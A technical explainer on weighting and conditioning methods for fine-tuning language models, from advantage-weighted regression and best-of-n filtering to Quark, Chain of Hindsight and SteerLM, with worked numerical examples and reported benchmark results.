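Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy sum at 7 and 8, and two answers to a hard proof at 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the worse answer to the sum gets a weight of 1,097 and the better answer to the proof gets a weight of 7.4. Training would mostly reproduce answers to easy questions, including the worse ones.

The exact formula doesn't have this problem, because $Z$ differs between prompts and cancels any constant added to all of one prompt's rewards. The training loss leaves $Z$ out, so developers instead subtract a baseline, the average reward for answers to the same prompt. The result is called the advantage. In this example, both prompts have advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, so both have weights of 0.61 and 1.65. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published in 2019, uses the weight $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$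 is the advantage.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, show why this nearly replaces $Z$. When advantages are small compared with $\beta$, $e^{A/\beta}$ is about $1 + A/\beta$, and since advantages average zero, the weights average about 1. The approximation gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. In the four-answer example, the average weight after subtracting the mean reward of 1.5 is 1.07 at $\beta = 3$, 1.74 at $\beta = 1$ and 5.8 at $\beta = 0.5$, so prompts whose answers vary widely in quality still get extra influence.

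### Keeping only the best answers

The simplest weights are 1 for kept examples and 0 for the rest. In best-of-n filtering, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model or checker picks the best, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on that answer. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which Hanze Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, repeats this cycle with fresh samples from the improved model.

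Filtering can have almost the same target as exponential weighting. If the model draws four times from the four equally likely answers above, the best draw has reward 3 with probability 0.68, reward 2 with 0.25, reward 1 with 0.06 and reward 0 with 0.004. These are close to the probabilities for $\beta = 1$. Unlike exponential weighting, best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If a faulty reward model scored the best answer at 300 instead of 3, the filter would pick the same answers as before, while the exponential weight would become enormous.

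Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, tested filtering in mathematics, where a program can check answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%, compared with 18.0% after SFT on 100,000 solutions from a public dataset. The filter discarded about 65% of the samples, including every attempt at problems the model never solved, so the training set favours problems the model could already solve.

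### Leftover Lunch: advantages on existing data

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, wanted to train on rewards without generating new text. Their method, A-LoL, starts with ordinary SFT on a dataset, so that the dataset roughly matches what the resulting reference model would write. They then freeze this model and train a small network on top of it to predict the model's average reward on a given prompt. The advantage of each answer in the dataset is its reward minus this prediction.

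They discard every answer with a negative advantage, which they found to be a substantial part of the data in all of their experiments. Each remaining answer gets the weight

$$A \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)$$

The ratio corrects for the difference between the model in training and the model that the data represent. Clipping keeps it close to 1. Without clipping, the loss fluctuated wildly. Setting both the advantage and the ratio to 1 gives plain SFT.

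A-LoL weights each answer by its advantage, not by the exponential of its advantage. Of the four answers above, it would discard two and give the others weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Baheti and colleagues also sample high-advantage answers more often during training, so the better of the two remaining answers would appear three times as often, with three times the weight, and count nine times as much as the other.

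A-LoL can use any score for a whole answer, including a sum of several scores. In two dialogue tasks it improved four or more qualities at once, such as fluency and safety, even with noisy training data. With a sum, a very fluent answer can score well despite being slightly unsafe, which a developer may not want.

### Repeating the step without drifting

AWR repeats the fit in cycles. In each cycle, the model writes new answers, and training fits a new model to them with more weight on the better ones. This multiplies the previous distribution by another factor of $e^{A/\beta}$, so two cycles at $\beta = 1$ have the same target as one at $\beta = 0.5$, and ten have the same target as one at $\beta = 0.1$. In principle, the model keeps moving down the table until it gives a single answer.

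Zhu, Sharma and colleagues found AWR unstable in practice. The loss exploded at $\beta = 0.1$, where an advantage of 1 already means a weight of about 22,000, so they used $\beta = 1$. Their alternative, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), drops the weights and fits the target probability directly with a squared error:

$$L = \bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - A/\beta\bigr)^2$$

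This loss can lower an answer's probability. The answer "32" has an advantage of −1.5, so at $\beta = 1$ its target is $0.25 \times e^{-1.5} = 0.056$, and training lowers its probability to that value. The loss is zero there, so it avoids the runaway behaviour of negative weights. However, the approximation $Z \approx 1$ gives the best answer a target of $0.25 \times e^{1.5} = 1.12$, which no probability can reach.

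On questions and answers from the website StackExchange, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, APA reached a higher reward than AWR, which was somewhat unstable at every setting tested. On a fixed dataset, AWR did better than APA, but neither improved much on the SFT model. APA did poorly there, probably because the squared error constrains only the answers in the data and leaves the model free to drift on others.

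Direct Advantage Regression keeps the weights and adds an anchor. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, penalise two divergences at once, one from the fixed reference model with strength $\alpha$ and one from the current model $\pi_t$ with strength $\beta$. The same derivation as above gives the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

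The first factor shrinks for answers that are more probable under the current model than under the reference model. With fixed rewards and perfect fitting, repeated cycles would converge to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\alpha}/Z$ instead of changing the model indefinitely.

In each cycle the model writes several answers per prompt, and a larger language model scores them. He and colleagues subtract the average score for the prompt, rescale the resulting advantages to a standard deviation of 1, and cap the weight at 20. Their best setting in the main test was $\alpha + \beta = 0.05$. At that value, an answer just 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, and one 0.15 below has a weight under 0.05, so the exponential works almost like a filter that keeps every above-average answer.

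That may explain why the method did only somewhat better than repeated SFT on the best of several answers (best-of-n). GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained 7-billion-parameter model with its starting point. On summaries of Reddit posts, Direct Advantage Regression won 98.3% of comparisons and best-of-n won 98.1%. The rates were 92.7% and 88.3% on helpfulness, and 85.8% and 84.4% on harmlessness. The methods differed more clearly in the length of their summaries, which averaged 250 characters with Direct Advantage Regression and 409 with best-of-n. The best-of-n models probably learned to write longer summaries because the scoring model rated them higher.

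Another of their tests weakens the case for the per-prompt baseline. The method came close to its best result even with only one answer per prompt, which leaves no average to subtract. Rescaling over the batch probably supplied a shared baseline, and the helpfulness prompts may not have differed enough in average reward for that to cause problems.

### Weights from the model's own probability

The remaining methods also multiply the SFT loss by a weight, but the weight comes from the model itself. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) proposed GOLD, which weights each token of a demonstration by the probability the model already gives it, multiplied by a reward. The aim was precision, because a reader of a summary only cares whether that summary is good, not whether the model covers everything a person might write.

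GOLD computes its rewards without human ratings. The reward that worked best for each token was the probability that a model trained with ordinary SFT gives to that token and the few that follow it, so unusual or badly written references count less. With BART, a pretrained text-generation model, GOLD raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference, from 20.7 to 22.0 on writing questions about a passage. Crowdworkers preferred its questions in 38% of 200 comparisons and the SFT model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied.

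GOLD reduced the model's coverage of the reference outputs. Perplexity on held-out references rose from 5.96 to 7.67, because GOLD puts little weight on references that are difficult for the model. Pang and He consider this acceptable for summaries and translations, where one good output is enough, but not for creative writing.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the main subject of Wu and colleagues, has an even simpler weight, the token's probability alone:

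$$L = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

The marker sg, for stop-gradient, means that the training software treats the weight as a constant. Multiplying by $p$ cancels the implied reward of $1/p$ described in the first section. A commenter on the paper's Hugging Face page wrote the change as one line of code. The method is nearly the same as GOLD with a constant reward of 1, which Pang and He had tested and found only slightly better than SFT.

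Wu and colleagues argue that the implied reward makes SFT's gradients excessively large when $p$ is small. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that no logit gets a push above 1 under SFT. DFT changes which tokens get the largest push, because the push on a demonstrated token's logit is $1 - p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT. In the three-token example of the first section, "42" starts at 0.245, and its push falls from 0.755 to 0.185. At $p = 0.01$ the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the model hardly learns the token. Since $p \cdot \nabla \log p = \nabla p$, DFT in effect maximises the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms, so a single unlikely token can lower the objective by at most 1.

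The effects were large and depended on the task. The first two rows of the table show average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for models trained on 100,000 worked solutions. The other rows show scores on a coding benchmark and a set of factual questions.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
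| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2% | 54.9% | 67.7% |
| Natural Questions | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

DFT fails on facts for the same reason that it ignores difficult tokens. The model assigns a low probability to a fact it hasn't learned, so DFT gives that fact almost no weight.

Part of the gain in mathematics may come from how the models were sampled. Wu and colleagues sampled solutions at temperature 1, directly from the model's probabilities. A single unlucky token can ruin a long solution, and DFT makes such tokens rarer by concentrating probability on those the model already favours. The effect was clear with GOLD. When Pang and He switched from greedy decoding to sampling among the 20 most probable tokens, BLEU on question writing fell from 14.1 to 10.1 for the SFT model but only from 16.1 to 15.4 for GOLD.

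### What an anchor adds

Reward weighting and DFT both scale the likelihood of good examples by weights that are never negative. In reward weighting, the weight comes from a judgment about the answer, while DFT's weight measures only the model's confidence. DFT therefore gives a confidently predicted mistake in a demonstration more weight than a surprising correct step. Its weights also change during training, because a token that becomes more probable gets more weight, which raises its probability further.

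In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression in which the model's own probabilities replace the exponential. They argue that because the weights come from the model being trained, training concentrates on fewer and fewer examples and the effective sample size shrinks. They counter this by adding a penalty to the DFT loss, equal to 0.05 times the KL divergence from the starting model.

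A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model averaged 31.4% on three multiple-choice tests before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 33.4% with SFT, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with DFT plus the anchor. The DFT average is 26.0% in another of the paper's tables. The anchor helped less on mathematics, tested with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The model scored 28.8% with the anchor and 27.8% with DFT alone after training on 10,000 examples, 27.2% and 27.7% after 30,000, and 30.5% and 26.0% after 100,000.

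The explanation doesn't fully account for the medical result. Adding the same anchor to plain SFT lowered its score to 31.0%. Each of the two changes made SFT worse on its own, but together they improved it by almost nine points, even though neither adds medical knowledge that the plain SFT model lacked. The anchored model may be better at applying what it already knows to multiple-choice questions. The anchor requires a second copy of the model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added weights needed 41 gigabytes and still scored 39.5%.

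RankTuner, introduced by Yu, Wei and colleagues in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), weights tokens in nearly the opposite direction. They observe that a token may have low probability because the model is wrong or because several words would fit, such as "essentially" and "basically". RankTuner therefore compares the demonstrated token's rank among the model's predictions with the expected rank of a token sampled from the model's own distribution. A token that ranks much lower than expected probably marks a real mistake by the model, so it gets a larger weight. Every weight lies between 0.5 and 2, so no token can dominate.

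In the three-token example, "42" ranks second and the expected rank is 1.42. RankTuner gives "42" a weight of 1.11, compared with 1 under SFT and 0.245 under DFT. Yu and colleagues report consistent gains in mathematical reasoning from emphasising such errors, while DFT improved results by giving them less weight. The two methods may be more alike than these weights suggest, since both put less weight on words that the model could replace with others. Neither method can distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones, so the developer still needs a reward for that.

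## Conditioning on rewards and attributes, from 2022

Reward weighting turns an answer's score into a weight on its loss. Conditional fine-tuning writes the score into the prompt instead, as in the earlier example that put "quality: low" before the answer 32 and "quality: high" before 42. The developer trains on all the answers and asks for the best label at use. With $c$ as the label, the loss is that of ordinary SFT:

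$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, c)$$

Training raises the probability of the bad answer, 32, but mainly after the words "quality: low", which the developer never puts in the prompt after training. The bad answers can therefore stay in the data, and the model still learns grammar, facts and formatting from them. An inoculation prompt works in a similar way, but uses an instruction instead of a label.

### From control codes to Decision Transformer

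Labels like these were first used to control style and topic. In 2019, Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues trained the language model CTRL on documents that each began with a control code describing the text. Users could then choose a code to get text of that kind.

Around the same time, researchers in reinforcement learning began to give models the desired reward as an input and train them to predict the actions that go with it. Jürgen Schmidhuber called this "upside-down" reinforcement learning. Lili Chen and colleagues built Decision Transformer on this idea in 2021. It learns from recorded attempts at a task, each stored as a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go at a step is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. If a game gives rewards of 0, 2 and 1 over three moves, the returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1. The model learns to predict each action from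 everything before it in the sequence, which is plain supervised learning. When using the model, the developer enters a high target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

### What the model learns, by Bayes' rule

The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the data. With a label in the prompt, that means the distribution of answers that carry the label. Bayes' rule gives it:

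$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

The denominator does not depend on the answer, so an answer's probability is proportional to how common it was times its chance of being good.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 answers to one prompt. Of these, 900 are of type A, which is good 10% of the time, and 100 are of type B, which is good 80% of the time.

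| Answer type | Share of the data | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Share when asked for good | Share when asked for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 810 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.10 | 80 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The label raises B from 10% to 47% of answers, so A is still more common, although B is eight times as likely to be good. The chance of a good answer rises from 17% to 43%, while a model that always gave B would reach 80%. Conditioning reweights the data and does not maximise quality. Greedy decoding can make the answers worse. If A and B were single tokens, a model that always took the more probable one would answer A every time, and only 10% of its answers would be good.

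The formula matches the reward-weighting target, except that $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ replaces $e^{r/\beta}$. If a fixed rule sets the label, such as "good" for any score above 3, each answer's chance of being good is either 0 or 1, and the target is the same as if the developer had discarded the low-scoring answers. Any advantage over filtering must then come from what the model learns from the answers that a filter discards.

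### Quark repeats the step

Ximing Lu and colleagues brought the idea to language-model fine-tuning in 2022 with Quark. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and Quark sorts them by score into equal groups called quantiles. Each group gets its own new token. The model then trains on every answer with its group's token in front, while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. In the next round, the model writes new answers after the top group's token, and the cycle repeats.

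Repeating the training makes up for the weakness in the example above. Each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 8, so if every round used only fresh samples, B's share would go from 10% to 47%, then 88%, then 98%. B's share rises more slowly if the training pool also keeps old answers. If the second round used equal numbers of old and new answers, B would reach 76% instead of 88%.

Lu and colleagues tested whether Quark could make GPT-2 large less toxic. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API, an online classifier. They took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these over all prompts. The average was 0.527 for the original model and 0.196 for the Quark model. Perplexity under a larger model, a rough measure of fluency, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5.

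These scores depend on the version of the classifier. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) rescored the same Quark model with the late-2023 version and got 0.148, a quarter lower.

They also found that Quark needed a change to work on summaries of Reddit posts. Training did not work well when they sorted the answers to all posts together, so they had the model write 96 summaries of each post and sorted those among themselves, a step they call crucial. It probably matters for the same reason that reward weighting uses a baseline for each prompt. If the model never writes a top-group answer to some kind of hard prompt, training never pairs the top token with such prompts, and the model has to generalize from other prompts what the token means there.

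### Korbak and colleagues compare five ways to use a score

The most direct comparison of conditioning with the methods of the previous sections comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They applied the feedback during pretraining, and trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They chose three faults that a program can score:

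- toxic sentences, scored by a classifier named Detoxify
- personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, found by a program named Scrubadub
- Python code that breaks PEP8, the language's style guide, found by a style checker

For each fault, they compared plain likelihood training with five other objectives. Filtering drops documents whose average score is below a threshold. Conditional training puts one of two tokens, for good or bad, before every sentence or line of code. Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good segments and the unlikelihood penalty on every token of bad ones. Reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) multiply each segment's loss by the exponentials described earlier.

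Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs to measure how often the models produced the fault. They measured general ability by estimating each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, assuming that a more capable small model would predict GPT-3's text better.

| Objective | Effect on the unwanted text | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
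| Conditional training | Best on toxicity and personal information, second to filtering on code style | Smallest for the gain |
| Filtering | Best or second-best on every fault | Largest of all methods on personal information and code |
| Unlikelihood | Large drop in toxicity, slight drop in the other two | Depends heavily on the task |
| Reward and advantage weighting | Slight drop | Significant |

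The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with plain training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The conditional model also matched the plain one at predicting the last word of a passage, and of the alternatives it came closest to the plain model after further training on a set of language-understanding tasks. On the code benchmark HumanEval, however, plain training beat most of the other objectives, and filtering, reward weighting and advantage weighting all matched or beat conditional training.

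Reward weighting probably did poorly because its weights are never negative, so toxic sentences still count as examples to imitate. Conditional training gives toxic sentences full weight but labels them with a different token from non-toxic ones.

The experiment's design favours conditional training in two ways. First, filtering judged whole documents while the tokens labelled single sentences, so a filter could discard a good document over a few bad sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked substantially better with labels on segments than on documents, which suggests that some of its lead comes from the finer labels. Second, the same programs produced the labels and scored the final samples, so a model could score better by learning which toxic text Detoxify misses as well as by avoiding toxicity.

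They then attacked the models with prompts written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. The prompts were meant to elicit bad text, and each of the ten rounds built on the most successful ones so far. Conditional training still beat plain training by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Every model's scores kept getting worse from round to round with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who kept trying could still get bad text out of all of them.

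To test the effect of timing, which is the important comparison for fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues trained plain models for half or nine-tenths of the tokens, then switched to the feedback objectives for the rest. For personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 when it covered only the second half and 0.0023 when it covered only about the last 300 million tokens. Even those 300 million tokens are a far larger share of training than fine-tuning usually gets. Labels introduced late have to change habits the model has already formed. Google's PaLM 2, also from 2023, added control tokens to only a fraction of its pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues cite good results on toxicity from it.

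### Chain of Hindsight puts both answers in one text

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a bad and a good answer to the same prompt into a single training example, whereas each example in Quark holds one answer and one label. An example might contain a question, the word "Bad:", a poor answer, the word "Good:", and a better answer. The model predicts the better answer with the poor one in its context, so it can learn how they differ. The loss excludes the feedback words. When the trained model is used, the prompt ends with "Good:" and contains no bad answer. Some of the training templates prepare the model for this by placing the good answer first.

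The two answers are often nearly the same, so a model could lower its loss by copying the first one. Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens to make copying harder. They also keep training on some ordinary pretraining text so the model does not lose general ability.

The human evaluation of Chain of Hindsight used 75 hired raters and models of around 6 billion parameters. The raters compared its outputs with those of each alternative and could declare a tie. The percentages are averages over three criteria for summaries and two for dialogue.

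| Alternative | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: alternative preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional SFT, one answer per example | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| SFT with unlikelihood on bad answers | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |

The margin over conditional SFT is nearly as large as the margin over plain SFT, so most of the gain seems to come from showing both answers together and little from the label alone. Unlikelihood training did worst, probably because it penalized ordinary words in answers that were only slightly worse than the ones they were paired with.

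Most templates add a few words about the task to the label, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary". This made little difference when Liu and colleagues compared it with bare "good" and "bad". Raters called 74.3% of pairs a tie, preferred the richer wording in 15.1%, and preferred the bare labels in 10.6%. Model size mattered more. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than the SFT methods on the smallest models and outperformed them only on larger ones. Small models may lack the capacity to compare two answers in their context.

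### SteerLM gives each answer several scores

A single quality label does not show why an answer is good. A long answer may score well because it is correct or merely because raters like length, and the label is the same either way. Yi Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA addressed this in 2023 with SteerLM, a four-step method that labels each answer on several attributes.

1. Train an attribute prediction model on answers that people have rated. It reads a prompt and an answer and predicts a score from 0 to 4 for each attribute.
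2. Run this model over a larger set of demonstrations, so that every answer has a full set of scores.
3. Fine-tune the language model on these demonstrations with the scores in the prompt. The scores form a short string, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, give the example helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0.
4. Sample new answers from the fine-tuned model with high scores in the prompt, and train on these as well. This step, named bootstrapping, plays the part that repeated rounds play in Quark.

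Because the second step relabels the data, people need to rate only a small part of it. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 contractors rated 37,120 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, whereas the work of comparing every possible pair would grow with the square of that number.

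Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter attribute model on these ratings and those in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used the model to relabel Open Assistant with nine attributes, then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the relabelled conversations. They left out the bootstrapping step because early trials showed minimal gains. For comparison, they ran plain SFT on the same conversations without labels. The main test was MT Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 grading each reply from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability the model gives to true answers rather than common falsehoods.

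| Labels used in training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Average reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| Open Assistant's attributes only | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| HelpSteer's attributes only | 7.36 | 0.556 | 1,022 |
| Both | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |

The demonstrations are the same in every row, so the labels made the difference. Replies also got longer at each step, ending nearly twice as long, because Wang and colleagues asked for the top score on verbosity. Some of the gain on MT Bench may reflect length, because GPT-4 judges that test and prefers longer replies, a preference Abadal Lloret and colleagues took steps to counter when they used it as a judge. Length can't explain the rise on TruthfulQA, because that test involves no writing.

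Removing the correctness label lowered the MT Bench score more than removing any other single attribute, to 6.92. Removing the helpfulness label raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training for helpfulness alone can reduce accuracy.

Because the scores are in the prompt, a user can change them without retraining the model. Raising the verbosity score lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score had a much smaller effect. The reading level, measured by a standard formula, rose from grade 8.5 to 9.1, a difference many readers would not notice.

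### SteerLM 2.0 checks the answers against the request

SteerLM trains the model to write answers conditioned on their scores, but its loss doesn't measure whether the answers the model writes for requested scores earn them. In principle they should, by Bayes' rule, but most prompts in the data come with a single answer, so the model has to infer from other prompts what an answer scoring 4 would look like for a given prompt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a second stage, SteerLM 2.0, which uses Bayes' rule to construct the target distribution of answers for the requested scores and trains the model toward it.

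For requested scores $a$, the target is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The term $P(y \mid x)$ comes from a plain SFT model, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ comes from the attribute model. The attribute model predicts a single number for each attribute, which is then spread into probabilities over the scores 0 to 4, with the spread chosen to match the training data.

The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, then writes ten answers to each prompt with the desired scores in the prompt. Each answer $y_i$ gets a weight and a baseline, where $Q_\theta$ is the model in training:

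$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

The method divides the weights and the baselines by their respective sums to get $w'_i$ and $b'_i$. Training then raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to $w'_i - b'_i$. When that difference is negative, training lowers the answer's probability, which can't happen to a sampled answer under ordinary conditional fine-tuning.

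In the earlier example with types A and B, the SteerLM model might give B only 30% of the time, instead of 47%, when asked for a good answer. If its ten samples hold seven of type A and three of type B, the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.129 for each A and 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 0.267 for each B. Dividing by the sum of all ten weights gives 0.076 and 0.157. At the start $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so every normalised baseline is 0.1, and each A gets a push of −0.024 and each B a push of +0.057. The pushes shrink as B becomes more common and reach zero when B's share is 47%. The method therefore makes the model follow Bayes' rule more exactly but does not raise the 47% ceiling.

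Wang and colleagues tested it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

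AlpacaEval and Arena Hard also test helpfulness by having a language model judge replies. SteerLM 2.0 gained on MT Bench and lost slightly on the other three tests, mostly by less than the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoint to keep, which favours the MT Bench results. These tests measure overall quality, not how closely replies match the requested scores, which the new stage was meant to improve. The training also used a single set of requested scores, so the second stage improves the model's response to that request and teaches it little about others.

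Labels helped more when the demonstrations varied in quality. SteerLM raised MT Bench scores from 6.75 to 7.44 on Open Assistant, whose volunteer authors differ widely, and from 7.96 to 8.17 on the synthetic data. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because asking for a good answer changes almost nothing when nearly every answer is already good.

### ALT writes the label in words

Quark's tokens are new to the model, which has to learn their meaning during training. Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced them with words the model has already learned. Their method, ALT, follows Quark's cycle of sampling, labelling and training, but its toxicity labels are "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". From the second round on, the model generates its samples conditioned on the desired label, such as "nontoxic". The loss adds a KL penalty for diverging from the reference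 model and a term that rewards varied output.

On the toxicity test, ALT had a toxicity score of 0.082 and Quark 0.148, measured with the same classifier version and at nearly the same perplexity. On prompts from outside the training domain, ALT scored 0.113 and Quark 0.193. This second gap may overstate ALT's advantage, because the Quark figure is identical to the one Lu and colleagues published and so probably reflects the older classifier. On Reddit summaries the gain was small, with an average reward of 3.58 for ALT and 3.52 for Quark, but ALT reached its score in fewer rounds.

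They also compared labels written as words with labels written as numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted replies to user questions into four categories, from "harmless and very helpful" to "harmful". One model was trained with these phrases as labels, and another with strings in SteerLM's style, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". With phrases, the number of harmless and very helpful replies rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. With numbers, the model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer. The numeric version was their own adaptation of SteerLM for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may handle numeric labels better.

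Longer feedback did not raise the reward. With free-form comments from GPT-3.5-Turbo on each summary, the reward was 2.82 after six rounds of training, compared with 2.89 for the initial SFT model. Abadal Lloret and colleagues attribute this to the commentator, which sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. The Bayes formula suggests another cause. A category such as "excellent" covers thousands of answers, so the model can learn what they share. A free-form comment fits perhaps one answer in the whole dataset, so the model learns little from it that applies to other prompts, and nobody can write a comment in advance that fits a summary the model has not yet generated.

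### Requests that the data cannot support

The Bayes formula divides by $p(c \mid x)$, the chance that an answer to this prompt carries the label. If no answer does, the formula is undefined, and the model's output depends on how the network extrapolates. For the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues requested the top score of 4 on complexity and verbosity, although the rated answers averaged 1.4 and 1.5. In HelpSteer2, where answers were about three times as long, they found that asking for 2 on both gave better replies than asking for 4. The averages there were 1.7 and 2.0, so the better request was also closer to the typical answer in the data.

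Combinations of scores can be rare even when each score is common. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so a model trained to condition on these scores would see almost no examples of correct but unhelpful answers.

Giving a whole record one label has another drawback in tasks with many steps. Suppose one recorded attempt starts well and ends badly, and another starts badly and ends well. Neither has a high return for the whole task, so a model prompted for a high return doesn't draw on either, even though their good halves would together make a successful attempt.

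### Luck and noisy labels

Return conditioning can also favor actions that got high returns by luck. Suppose half of the recorded attempts use a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the other half use a safe action that always gives 6. Every attempt with a return of 10 used the gamble, so a model asked for 10 gambles every time and gets 1 on average, although it would get 6 if asked for 6.

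David Brandfonbrener and colleagues made this exact in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) by bounding the gap between the return requested and the return obtained. The bound requires that the data contain the requested return often enough, that the target fall by exactly the reward received at each step, and that each step go as expected except with a small probability $\epsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one unexpected step is at most $\epsilon H$, and the return can then fall by at most $H$. Luck alone can therefore add up to $\epsilon H^2$ to the gap, a limit that quadruples when the task is twice as long.

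Writing a single answer meets the third condition, because choosing a token always appends that token. The randomness comes from the grader, which can mislabel answers. In the example with types A and B, if 10% of labels are wrong, A's chance of a good label rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and B's falls from 0.80 to 0.74. When the model is asked for a "good" answer, the share of B then drops from 47% to 31%. Label errors do the most harm when the common answer is bad, because many copies of it are then labeled good.

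The HelpSteer2 ratings show how noisy human labels can be. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At first the kappa for helpfulness was only 0.47. They used at least three raters for each answer, added two more when the three disagreed strongly, clarified the guidelines, and threw out about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose to 0.79, but agreement on complexity reached only 0.43, which limits how faithfully a model trained on these ratings can follow a request for a given level of complexity.

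### Models that ignore the request

A model can ignore its labels even when they are clean. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several variants of Decision Transformer on simulated robots, with 30 attempts at each target return. The actual return often differed widely from the target, and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, the models barely responded to the target.

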